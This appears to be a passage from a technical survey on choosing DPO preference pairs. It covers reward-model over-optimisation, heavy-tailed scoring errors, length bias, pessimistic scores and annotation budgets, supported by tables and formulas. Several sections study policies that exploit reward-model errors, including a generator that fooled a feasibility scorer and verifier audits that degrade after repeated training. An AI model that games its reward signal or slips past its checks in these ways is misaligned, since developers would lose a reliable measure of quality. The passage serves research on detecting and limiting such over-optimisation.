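| Best-vs-random, N = 5 | 1.45 SD | 0.73 SD | 1.26 SD |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 5 | 2.33 SD | 1.16 SD | 2.01 SD |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 16 | 3.53 SD | 1.77 SD | 3.06 SD |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 200 | 5.49 SD | 2.75 SD | 4.76 SD |

The ratio of quality to error is $\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}=0.58$ in every row because the pairing rules use only the score. Moving from all-pairs to best-vs-worst at N = 200 makes the average contrast almost five times as large but leaves this ratio unchanged. A wide reward gap therefore protects against random mistakes, but not against a reward model that consistently rewards the wrong feature.

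A developer needs a better score to improve the ratio. In this example, averaging the scores of two reward models with independent errors raises the ratio from 0.58 to 0.82. But if both models overvalue long answers, averaging doesn't remove that error.

### Rare but large errors

Normally distributed errors are a favourable case because very large ones almost never occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers errors that are independent of quality and whose tail thins out faster than any exponential curve, as a normal tail does. If quality has no upper limit, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

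*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, with the correlation between score and quality approaching zero very slowly as the score rises. In the normal model at $\rho=0.5$, the correlation among the top 1% of responses is still 0.18. When errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the correlation can become negative, so that pushing the score higher lowers quality.

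Suppose scores follow the normal model at $\rho=0.5$, except that the reward model overrates 1% of responses so badly that they outrank all others, and underrates another 1% so badly that they fall below all others. Both groups are of ordinary quality. The average quality gap in best-vs-worst pairs is about 1.1 SD at N = 5, 1.5 SD at N = 20, 1.3 SD at N = 60 and 0.4 SD at N = 200, while the score gap keeps widening. Sampling beyond about 20 or 30 responses mostly finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

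The reward model tends to overrate the best of N and underrate the worst of N. If only the overrating errors exist in this example, the quality gap at N = 200 is about 0.2 SD under best-vs-random, 1.4 SD under random-vs-worst and 1.6 SD under best-vs-worst. If only the underrating errors exist, the first two figures swap. Pairing the best response with the worst instead of a random one can therefore dilute the overrating errors, but it also brings in any underrating errors.

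Underrating is probably harder to notice than overrating. Someone who reads the trained model's answers will see a feature that has become too common, but may not notice that a kind of good answer has disappeared.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that penalising divergence from the reference model doesn't prevent over-optimisation when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference model writes a response once in a million samples and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand samples has a KL divergence of only about 0.006, but its average score is about 10 points higher.

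Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect because it never makes a response more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies rewards whose tails shrink roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$, where a smaller $\theta$ means a heavier tail. The reward of a best-of-n policy then grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. From n = 5 to n = 200, $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$ rises 1.8-fold for $\theta=2$, which corresponds to a normal distribution, and almost elevenfold for $\theta=0.5$. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failures possible in RLHF with a divergence penalty.

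This protection applies to the sampled responses, but a DPO policy trained on them can lose it. With N = 5 and $\beta=0.1$, the independent version of best-vs-random targets a best-of-41 policy, which can make a response up to 41 times as common. Best-vs-worst has no such limit at the usual settings.

### Length

People and judge models often prefer longer answers, so a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score longer answers higher. Suppose the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt is 0.3, and that responses average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 100. At N = 5, the chosen response under best-vs-worst is then about 70 tokens longer than the rejected one on average, and it is longer in about 70% of pairs. Under best-vs-random, it is about 44 tokens longer on average and longer in about 63% of pairs. At N = 16, the average difference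 under best-vs-worst rises to 106 tokens, and the chosen response is longer in 78% of pairs.

Some of this difference may reflect real quality, since a longer answer can be more complete. If true quality correlates at 0.1 with length, a perfect reward model would still produce a difference of 23 tokens in best-vs-worst pairs at N = 5. The other 47 tokens would then come from the reward model overvaluing length. The DPO loss does not distinguish between these two parts, and training can exaggerate a difference like this, as Geng and colleagues found with section headings and Gui and colleagues with answer length.

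For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues excluded pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. They also instructed the judge to focus on the final answer and not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning before it. They compared the finished models with other models, not with versions trained without the length filter, so their evaluation doesn't show how much the filter helped.

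A rough calculation suggests that such a filter reduces length bias without removing it. The calculation uses the same correlation of 0.3 and assumes that the logarithm of length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. At N = 5, the filter removes about 30% of best-vs-worst pairs. The share in which the chosen response is longer falls from 70% to 63%, and the average excess length falls from about 19% to 7%. The remaining bias comes from the smaller length differences that the filter allows. The filter may also discard useful pairs, such as a complete answer and one that stops halfway.

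A developer could go further by keeping equal numbers of pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a shorter one, or by adjusting scores for length before ranking. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple length adjustment for choosing which of N answers to return to a user, and it did as well as or better than more complex adjustments. Adjusting for length also removes any real link between length and quality, so it works best when the task gives little reason for answers to differ in length.

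### Choosing pairs by gap and distance

Length is only one of many features that can differ between two responses. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a general measure that favours pairs with a large reward gap but few other differences. For a pair with reward gap $r_\Delta$, the distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a reward gap of 0.030 and a total distance of 450 scores lower than one with a gap of 0.025 and a total distance of 350, because the second pair has a larger reward gap per unit of distance.

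For each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM from five responses. They compared this with best-vs-worst pairing on the same responses, using ArmoRM scores and DPO at $\beta=0.1$. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Model trained | Source of responses | AlpacaEval, best-vs-worst | AlpacaEval, DCRM | Arena-Hard, best-vs-worst | Arena-Hard, DCRM |
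|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | itself | 22.4% | 22.4% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | itself | 22.8% | 24.8% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | itself | 27.0% | 28.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 17.4% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 21.7% | 16.0% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | Mistral-7B | 23.0% | 26.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% |

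DCRM did at least as well as best-vs-worst on AlpacaEval in every comparison. Most individual gains are uncertain because each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but together they suggest a small benefit. For on-policy responses, the average reward gap was 10% to 15% smaller in DCRM pairs than in best-vs-worst pairs, and the edit distance was 13% to 18% smaller. Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama-2 gained nothing from its own responses because those responses were already similar to one another.

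The reward gap is still essential. When Huang and Goyal removed it from the formula and chose the two closest responses, Llama-2's LC win rate fell to 14.8%, not far above its starting value of 12.6%. When they removed the edit distance instead, the win rate rose to 24.0% but the Arena-Hard score fell, so it is unclear which measure of distance matters. Choosing similar responses is also risky, because near-duplicate pairs are the most likely to lower the chosen response's probability.

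To see what a model might learn from the pairs, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in 200 pairs from each dataset. They counted a difference as desirable if it concerned a relevant feature, such as correctness, and favoured the chosen response. In best-vs-worst pairs from Llama-2, only 42% of the differences were desirable. The others included differences in tone and writing style. The features that changed most in the trained model's answers were largely those that differed most in the training pairs.

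DCRM pairs had almost the same share of desirable differences as best-vs-worst pairs for Llama-2, and about 45% instead of 43% for Llama-3.2. This is only weak evidence that DCRM works by making the contrast purer. Answer lengths also changed little with either method. Llama-2's answers became about 2% longer after training on best-vs-worst pairs and 4% longer with DCRM, so best-vs-worst pairing doesn't always make answers much longer.

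The clearest failures in the study came from pairs in which the chosen response always came from one source and the rejected response from another. After training on chosen responses from Gemma-2-9B and rejected ones from Mistral-7B, Llama-2 used more emojis and its raw AlpacaEval win rate fell. In a mathematics experiment, Huang and Goyal used human solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model, which had learned to write more digits, began to repeat meaningless calculations.

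### Experiments on over-optimisation

The standard way to measure over-optimisation dates from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one large reward model as the true measure of quality and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and checked the scores from the large one. For best-of-n sampling, true reward followed the curve

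$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each smaller reward model. True reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and then falls, while the smaller model's score continues to rise. For best-of-5, $d$ is 0.90. For best-of-41, the independent best-vs-random target at $\beta=0.1$, it is 1.65. The policy can therefore pass the peak even if every response in its training data lies before it.

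*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern for DPO and related methods. These methods train no separate reward model, but quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The decline often began before the first pass through the data was complete. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) cite both papers in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* as evidence that a divergence penalty alone doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

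Label noise makes the decline start earlier. Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a reward model was trained on preference labels that were 25% wrong, about the rate at which human labellers disagree. Best-of-N sampling with that reward model got worse once N exceeded 16.

None of these experiments separates the effect of best-vs-worst pairing from that of best-vs-random pairing. A test that did so would train policies under both rules from the same samples and track the reward-model score alongside an independent measure of quality. Khaki and colleagues trained policies under both rules but compared only their benchmark results. Huang and Goyal did not train a best-vs-random model.

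If errors have no heavy tails, the normal model suggests that the average score in such a test should rise roughly in proportion to the average reward gap in the first on-policy update. At N = 5, the gap is 2.33 SD for best-vs-worst pairs and 1.45 SD for best-vs-random pairs, so the best-vs-worst step would be about 1.6 times as large, with the same mix of quality and error. After the same number of steps, the best-vs-worst policy would be further along the curve and could look more over-optimised, even though the two policies should have similar quality at equal scores. A fair comparison should therefore match the policies by score or divergence rather than by training time.

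If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, their effect on the preference pairs depends on which end of the ranking has more of them. Xiao and colleagues' results at N = 200 suggest that the bottom does, because using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one did harm, while using the highest-scored response as the chosen one worked well. But the lowest-scored responses may have been real failures rather than scoring mistakes, and the AlpacaEval judge may share some of the reward model's biases, which would hide errors at the top.

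### A score that selects well can build poor pairs

Developers often choose a reward model by checking how well it picks the best of N responses. This doesn't test how well it scores the responses at the bottom of the ranking, and best-vs-worst pairing uses one of them in every pair. Pukdee and colleagues make the related point that a higher score doesn't necessarily make a comparison more informative.

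Suppose a response must satisfy two conditions. Response A satisfies both, B only the first, and C only the second. A score that mainly measures the first condition ranks them A, B, C, so the best and worst responses form the pair A–C, which trains the model to satisfy the first condition. A score that mainly measures the second ranks them A, C, B. It also selects A as the best response, but the pair is now A–B, which trains the model to satisfy the second.

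In an appendix to *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) describe training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to propose engine designs. A design succeeds if it is physically feasible and has the required mass. A learned scorer gave each design one score for feasibility and one for mass. The model wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 requirements. For each ranking rule, they paired each of the four highest-ranked designs, as the chosen response, with one of the four lowest-ranked, as the rejected response, which gave 4,000 pairs.

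Three of the rules multiplied the feasibility score by a weight and added the mass score. The fourth, a hard gate, ranked the designs judged feasible by mass and placed all others below them. The contrast columns show how much the chosen designs exceeded the rejected ones on each condition, measured by the true feasibility check and the error in mass.

| Rule for ranking designs | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Success per design | Success with 16 designs |
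|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| Weight 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| Weight 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% | 75.8% |

The last column is the share of requirements for which a common selection procedure found a successful design among 16. Cieślak and Łubiński had chosen the weight of 0.005 because it worked best for selecting a single design on validation data. They predicted its pairs would train a policy within 4 points of the hard gate's, but the policy fell 19 points short. The designs in each pair differed mostly in mass, so the pairs provided little information about feasibility, whereas pairs made with a weight of 1 had the opposite problem. The weight of 0.1 matched the hard gate even though the two rules shared only 15% of their pairs.

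Choosing a score by how evenly its pairs cover each condition failed when Cieślak and Łubiński tested it on another task, writing programs to process heart recordings within time and memory limits, with predictions fixed in advance. Their balanced score didn't match the hard gate for any of three model families, although two of the comparisons are hard to interpret because the models performed poorly overall. On school maths problems, where the two rules gave nearly the same pairs, the trained models did equally well. They call this evidence thin, but the engine result shows that testing how well a score selects the best response can't establish that it is suitable for building pairs.

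The same study contains an extreme case of over-optimisation. The researchers trained another kind of generator directly on the scorer's outputs instead of sampling from a language model, and they did not limit the generator to valid settings. The scorer gave the generator's designs a 99.99% chance of being feasible, but only 1.8% were. Sampling N responses from a language model is a much less aggressive search, which limits the damage, but repeated training can extend the search.

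### Repeated rounds with the same scorer

Many developers alternate between sampling and training, using the latest policy to generate the next set of responses. Each round then compounds the scoring errors of the previous one. If a policy learns to imitate its best-of-5 responses exactly, the best of five new samples is equivalent to a best-of-25 response from the original model, and a third round reaches best-of-125.

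Suppose again that the reward model badly overrates 1% of the original model's responses. The best of five is one of these responses for 5% of prompts in the first round, 22% in the second and 72% in the third. Sampling small batches over several rounds can therefore lead to the same errors as sampling one very large batch. These numbers only illustrate the trend, because real DPO may move the policy more or less in each round than assumed here.

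Cieślak and Łubiński ran a second round on the engine task with the same scorer. They started from a policy trained on pairs made with a weight of 1 and built new pairs in the same way. Compared with the average first-round policy, success per design rose from 13.4% to 15.5%, but success with 16 designs fell from 59.6% to 33.5%. At least one of the 16 designs succeeded for only 35% of requirements. If every design had an independent 15.5% chance of success, that figure would be 93%.

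The policy had learned to write similar designs, so it succeeded repeatedly on some requirements and failed on most others. The spread of successful designs fell by more than half, and two of the four structural families disappeared. A second round that started from the same policy but used the hard gate produced more varied designs. It reached 35.6% success per design and 62.1% with 16 designs. The loss of variety therefore depended on how the scores were combined and was not an unavoidable result of a second round.

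Less variety also makes the next round's pairs less useful. If all N responses have the same flaw, no pairing rule can teach the model to avoid it. If the policy no longer produces a good kind of answer because the reward model scored it too low, new samples will not reveal the mistake.

The paper's main result is that repeated training can also make a scorer harder to check. After the first round of engine training, 87% of designs were feasible, up from 26%, so nearly all remaining failures were feasible designs with the wrong mass. The feasibility score can't separate those failures from successes, so its AUROC for predicting overall success fell from 0.80 to 0.51, close to chance. It still detected infeasible designs with an AUROC of at least 0.94 on policies trained in the same way.

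If a share $q$ of failures already satisfy the condition that a scorer measures, even a perfect scorer of that condition has an AUROC for overall success of

$$1-\frac q2$$

At $q=0.97$, this is 0.515. A developer who takes the low number as a sign of a bad scorer may retrain it on new samples, which can make it worse. In the heart-recording task, the original scorer perfectly detected programs that broke the time or memory limits. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on the new policy's outputs, using overall success as the label. Its AUROC on the original model's outputs fell to about 0.9 for neural networks and to between 0.5 and 0.6 for decision-tree models. Retraining with the correct labels and adding older outputs that included such failures kept the AUROC at 1.0.

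These scorers were small and the limits were easy to check, so the size of the effect may differ for large reward models. But the problem applies to repeated best-vs-worst pairing. As the policy improves, the worst of N responses no longer shows the early failures. A developer should keep some of those failures to test whether the reward model still scores them low.

### Pessimistic scores

Another remedy is to lower the score of any response whose high rating might be a mistake. Xu and colleagues do this with pessimistic fine-tuning (PET), which starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, PET samples several responses, picks the one the current reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to a reference response. A second term in the training objective keeps the reward model consistent with the original preference data. If the model overrates a certain kind of response,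 best-of-n sampling keeps selecting it, and PET keeps lowering its score unless the preference data support the high rating.

On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train policies on the pessimistic scores, without a divergence penalty. These policies moved far from the reference model but still performed as well as or better than policies trained with DPO and other standard methods, so a large divergence doesn't always mean over-optimisation.

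A divergence penalty can itself act as a form of pessimism. Ichihara and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to a version of best-of-N sampling that includes this penalty. The method gives the best result for the worst possible scoring error, provided that the overrating $\Delta R$ satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Delta R(x,y)/\beta}\le 1$$

No response can then be overrated by more than $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This limit is $4.6\beta$ for a response with 1% probability and $13.8\beta$ for one with a one-in-a-million probability. The penalty protects against large errors on unlikely responses but allows for little error on responses that the model often writes, so it offers little protection if the reward model overvalues a common habit, such as adding an unnecessary summary.

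The cautious approach is to use a pessimistic score to pick the chosen response and an optimistic score to pick the rejected one, so that a response is rejected only if even its most favourable score is low. PET lowers the scores of overrated responses, so it should help a developer avoid choosing them, but it doesn't raise the scores of good responses that the reward model underrates. With several reward models, a developer could choose the response with the highest minimum score and reject the one with the lowest maximum score. This would reduce errors in both choices when the models' scores differ, but it would not correct a bias that all the models share.

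## The cost of sampling and annotation

To build one best-vs-worst pair, a developer pays to generate N responses, judge them, and train on two of them. Which cost is largest depends mainly on whether a model or a person judges the responses.

### Scoring with a model

A reward model scores each response once, so every pairing rule needs the same compute for generation and scoring, and the rules differ only in the compute they need for training. As a rough estimate, if running the policy once over one response takes one unit of compute, generating a response takes one unit and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes another. Training on the response takes about four units, three for the policy and one for the reference model.

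At N = 16, generating and scoring the responses takes 32 units of compute per prompt. Training on the best-vs-worst pair then adds 8 units per pass through the data. Training on all 120 pairs adds 960 units if the code processes each pair separately, but only 64 if it runs each response once and reuses the result in every pair. In practice, these counts understate generation time because the model writes one token at a time.

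Judging can take the most compute when the judge is a large language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to score responses on four qualities. Calculating the score directly from the probabilities the judge gave to the digits 1 to 5 was about 15 times as fast as having the judge reason before scoring.

The direct method ranked 76.7% of 60,829 UltraFeedback pairs correctly and produced no ties. With reasoning, the judge ranked 73.5% correctly and tied on 11.3%. Melikidze and colleagues concluded that the direct method was more accurate as well as faster. It is clearly faster, but if a tie counts as half right, reasoning is more accurate, at 79.2%.

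### Comparisons by people

With human annotators, the pairing rule changes how much judging is needed. The table shows the maximum number of comparisons an annotator needs to make when comparing two responses at a time.

| Task | Rule that needs it | Comparisons | N = 5 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order two random responses | none of the four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find the best, or the worst | best-vs-random, random-vs-worst | N − 1 | 4 | 15 |
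| Find both | best-vs-worst | about 3N/2 | 6 | 22 |
| Rank all N | all-pairs | about N log₂ N | 8 | 49 |
| Compare every pair directly | all-pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 10 | 120 |

Finding the best and worst responses together takes fewer comparisons than two separate searches. With 16 responses, the annotator first compares them in eight pairs. The best response must be among the eight winners and the worst among the eight losers, and finding each takes seven more comparisons, for a total of 22. Ranking all 16 responses with merge sort, a standard method that combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes at most 49 comparisons. If the annotator is consistent, that ranking is enough to label all 120 pairs.

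Best-vs-worst pairing makes poor use of annotators' work. At N = 16, it turns 22 human judgements into one training pair, although each judgement already provides a labelled pair that DPO could use.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Based on their trade-off between margin and connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when preference labels are the bottleneck and a smaller N when generation is. In their experiment on real text, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 matched 8,192 pairs at N = 2 but required 32,768 generated responses, twice as many as the larger dataset.

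The N = 16 dataset has a quarter as many pairs as the N = 2 dataset, so it saves annotation only if finding the best of 16 responses takes less work than four ordinary comparisons. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, because every response except the winner must lose once. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best response takes at most $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ comparisons, which is four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in the tournament. Labelling the N = 16 dataset this way would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for N = 2. Their figure makes more sense where a person can pick out the best item at a glance, as in their example of choosing among images.

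To see how a budget might divide, suppose a developer can afford either 80,000 responses scored by a reward model or 20,000 human comparisons. Suppose also that some feature of the text correlates weakly with the score. The feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses grows in proportion to the score gap, and the random variation in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The strength of the signal is therefore proportional to

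$$\text{score gap}\times\sqrt{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The table gives this strength for best-vs-worst pairs with normally distributed scores, relative to N = 2.

| N | Average gap | Pairs from 80,000 scored responses | Signal | Pairs from 20,000 human comparisons | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 SD | 40,000 | 1.00 | 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.33 SD | 16,000 | 1.30 | 3,333 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 3.53 SD | 5,000 | 1.11 | 909 | 0.67 |

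The signal peaks at N = 5, a common choice, with a reward model and at N = 2 with human comparisons. If finding the best and worst of 16 responses took an annotator no more work than one comparison, the signal at N = 16 would be 3.1 times as strong as at N = 2, which is consistent with Pukdee and colleagues' rule.

The same calculation favours all-pairs when a model does the scoring. To match the signal from all-pairs, best-vs-worst needs about 18% more prompts at N = 5 and 2.2 times as many at N = 16. The calculation ignores labelling errors. It also ignores the benefit of more varied prompts, which is a further reason to keep N small. But for a developer who has run out of prompts, drawing more samples per prompt may be the only way to use the remaining budget.

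Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tested this kind of division by training DPO policies from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model, with a reward model in place of human annotators. When they drew more samples per prompt, they used fewer prompts to keep the number of annotated responses the same. The table shows how often a second reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the starting model's, averaged over three runs.

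| Samples per prompt | Prompts used | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 4 | one half | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | one quarter | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| 128 | one in 64 | 52.9% | – | – |
| 128, with 64 times the annotations | all | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

Four samples were slightly better than two on all three datasets. Eight were best on the helpfulness prompts but clearly worse on harmlessness. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a model can learn helpfulness from a few high-quality responses, while learning to avoid harm takes a wider variety of examples.

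They assumed that annotation costs grow in proportion to the number of responses, an assumption that fits a reward model better than a person. If an annotator compared responses in pairs, the four-sample runs would need twice as many comparisons, and the eight-sample runs 2.5 times as many, as the two-sample runs. The small gain from four samples might not justify the cost of the extra comparisons.

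### Pass-or-fail scores

For mathematics and programming, a developer can often check answers automatically, so judging is cheap. But if the check gives only pass or fail, best-vs-worst reduces to pairing a passing response with a failing one, and a prompt yields a pair only if both occur. If each response passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

| Pass rate | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
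|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% or 80% | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

A larger N yields more pairs per prompt but fewer per response. At a pass rate of 5%, a developer generates about 22 responses for each usable pair at N = 4 and 29 at N = 16. If prompts are plentiful, a small N therefore requires less sampling, but it skews the dataset towards prompts of medium difficulty. A prompt with a 50% pass rate is almost five times as likely to yield a pair as one with a 5% pass rate at N = 4, but less than twice as likely at N = 16.

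The developer can avoid most of this trade-off by stopping sampling as soon as a prompt has produced one pass and one fail. With a limit of 16 samples, a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 11.3 responses on average, and one with a 50% pass rate needs three. Each prompt is just as likely to yield a pair as it would be with a fixed 16 samples.

A second criterion, such as length, can also produce pairs from prompts where every response passes. In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to call the right tools in an online shop. In their simplest DPO runs, they preferred correct responses to incorrect ones, and shorter correct responses to longer ones. Pairs of two correct responses can train a model to be brief, but they contain no information about which answers are correct.

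Training on these pairs did not stop the model from reasoning at length before every action. Ge and colleagues did stop it by using a different score that penalised long reasoning more on easy prompts, selecting pairs at random but favouring large score gaps, and adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. These changes shortened the trained model's output but did not reduce the work of building the pairs.

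### Stopping early

When scores are continuous, it is harder to tell when to stop. The method in *BEACON* fits a normal distribution to the scores seen so far and estimates how much further sampling would improve the best one. It continues as long as

$$h\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)>\frac{c}{\sigma}$$

Here $z$ is the best score so far, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the fitted mean and spread, and $c$ is the penalty the developer assigns to each additional sample. The function $h$ comes from a precomputed table and depends on how many samples remain. Sampling stops early when the scores are all similar or when the best is already far above the mean.

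The paper tests this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Over seven rounds of sampling and training, drawing between 3 and 16 responses per problem gave accuracy comparable to always drawing 16. The average number of responses per problem fell as training went on. Always drawing 16 requires 840,000 responses over the seven rounds, and always drawing the minimum of three requires 157,500, so the reduction could not have exceeded 81%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 80% comes from separate question-answering experiments that involved no DPO training.

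In the DPO comparison, which the researchers call preliminary, they also scored responses differently in the two sets of runs. In the early-stopping runs, they doubled positive reward-model scores for correct final answers and halved them for incorrect ones, while the fixed-16 runs used the original scores. Better labels may therefore have offset some of the harm from drawing fewer samples.

The stopping rule also depends only on the best response. In a best-vs-worst pair, another sample widens the gap if it is better than the current best or worse than the current worst. A rule based on the gap would therefore stop later at the same price per sample.

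Drawing samples one at a time is also slow. In a test on mathematics questions, drawing four at a time was 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 17.2.

### Judging fewer responses

If annotation costs much more than generation, a developer can generate many responses and judge only two. Jinnai and Honda's method, annotation-efficient preference optimisation (AEPO), picks the two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ that maximise

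$$\bar u(y_1)+\bar u(y_2)-\lambda\,u(y_1,y_2)$$

The function $u$ measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and $\bar u(y)$ is roughly the average similarity of $y$ to the other samples. The first two terms favour typical responses, because Jinnai and Honda treat typicality as a sign of quality. The last term favours two responses that differ from each other. An annotator then decides which of the two is better.

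With $\lambda=1$, AEPO scored 60.3% on AlpacaFarm and 71.6% on harmlessness, about three points above random pairs with the same number of annotations. On helpfulness it scored 62.1%, below best-vs-worst with eight samples. Annotating all 128 responses improved on random pairs by 10.2 points on AlpacaFarm and 4.1 on harmlessness, so AEPO achieved about a third of that gain on AlpacaFarm and four fifths on harmlessness. With $\lambda=0$, which selects two typical responses without requiring them to differ, AEPO scored 55.3% on AlpacaFarm, worse than random pairs. AEPO also has to generate far more responses than random pairing does.

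Melikidze and colleagues choose the two responses by predicted quality instead. Thirty open models answer each prompt, and a set of small reward models, updated as labels arrive, gives each answer a range of plausible scores. Their first method, DRTS, draws a random score from each range and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. The second, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's. Both methods approximate best-vs-worst pairing without annotating all 30 responses.

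They trained the same Tülu model as Pan and colleagues with DPO. The table shows the average gain over four benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Pairs | Responses judged per prompt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 | 4.6 |
| Best-vs-random, N = 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 30 | 30 | 11.1 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 |
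| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 13.7 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB needed one fifteenth as many judgements as best-vs-worst. Their small lead over best-vs-worst is doubtful, because the average gains over five runs were 11.4 and 10.1 points. With these methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat 60,000 random or best-vs-random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain comparison did worse than choosing at random.

Always preferring the larger Qwen model's response required no judging and gave the highest average benchmark score, mostly because of its AlpacaEval 2 result. Pairs chosen this way worked much less well with SimPO and IPO, and they produced a weaker reward model than random pairs did.

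All 30 models still have to answer every prompt, and the small reward models must process every answer. The method therefore saves money when people or a very large model provide the labels, but probably not when an ordinary reward model does. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also reports better results for the same number of labels, but its selection rule requires the language model's gradient for every candidate example. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one full gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. *ActiveDPO* proposes ways to reduce the computing resources required, but still describes the calculation as demanding.

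A later study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from active selection. It trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on their own responses, collecting new labels during training. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

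Active selection seemed to prevent some failed runs. When the smallest Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and results varied greatly between runs. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

Melikidze and colleagues chose from the responses of 30 models of widely varying quality, so a good selection rule could find much larger quality gaps than random pairing. Oh and colleagues chose from one policy's own responses, which probably varied less. They also selected pairs using implicit rewards, which can't distinguish between pairs at the start of training and later often favour pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Neither study tested a separate quality estimate on N samples from a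 single policy, the case most relevant to the usual best-vs-worst recipe.
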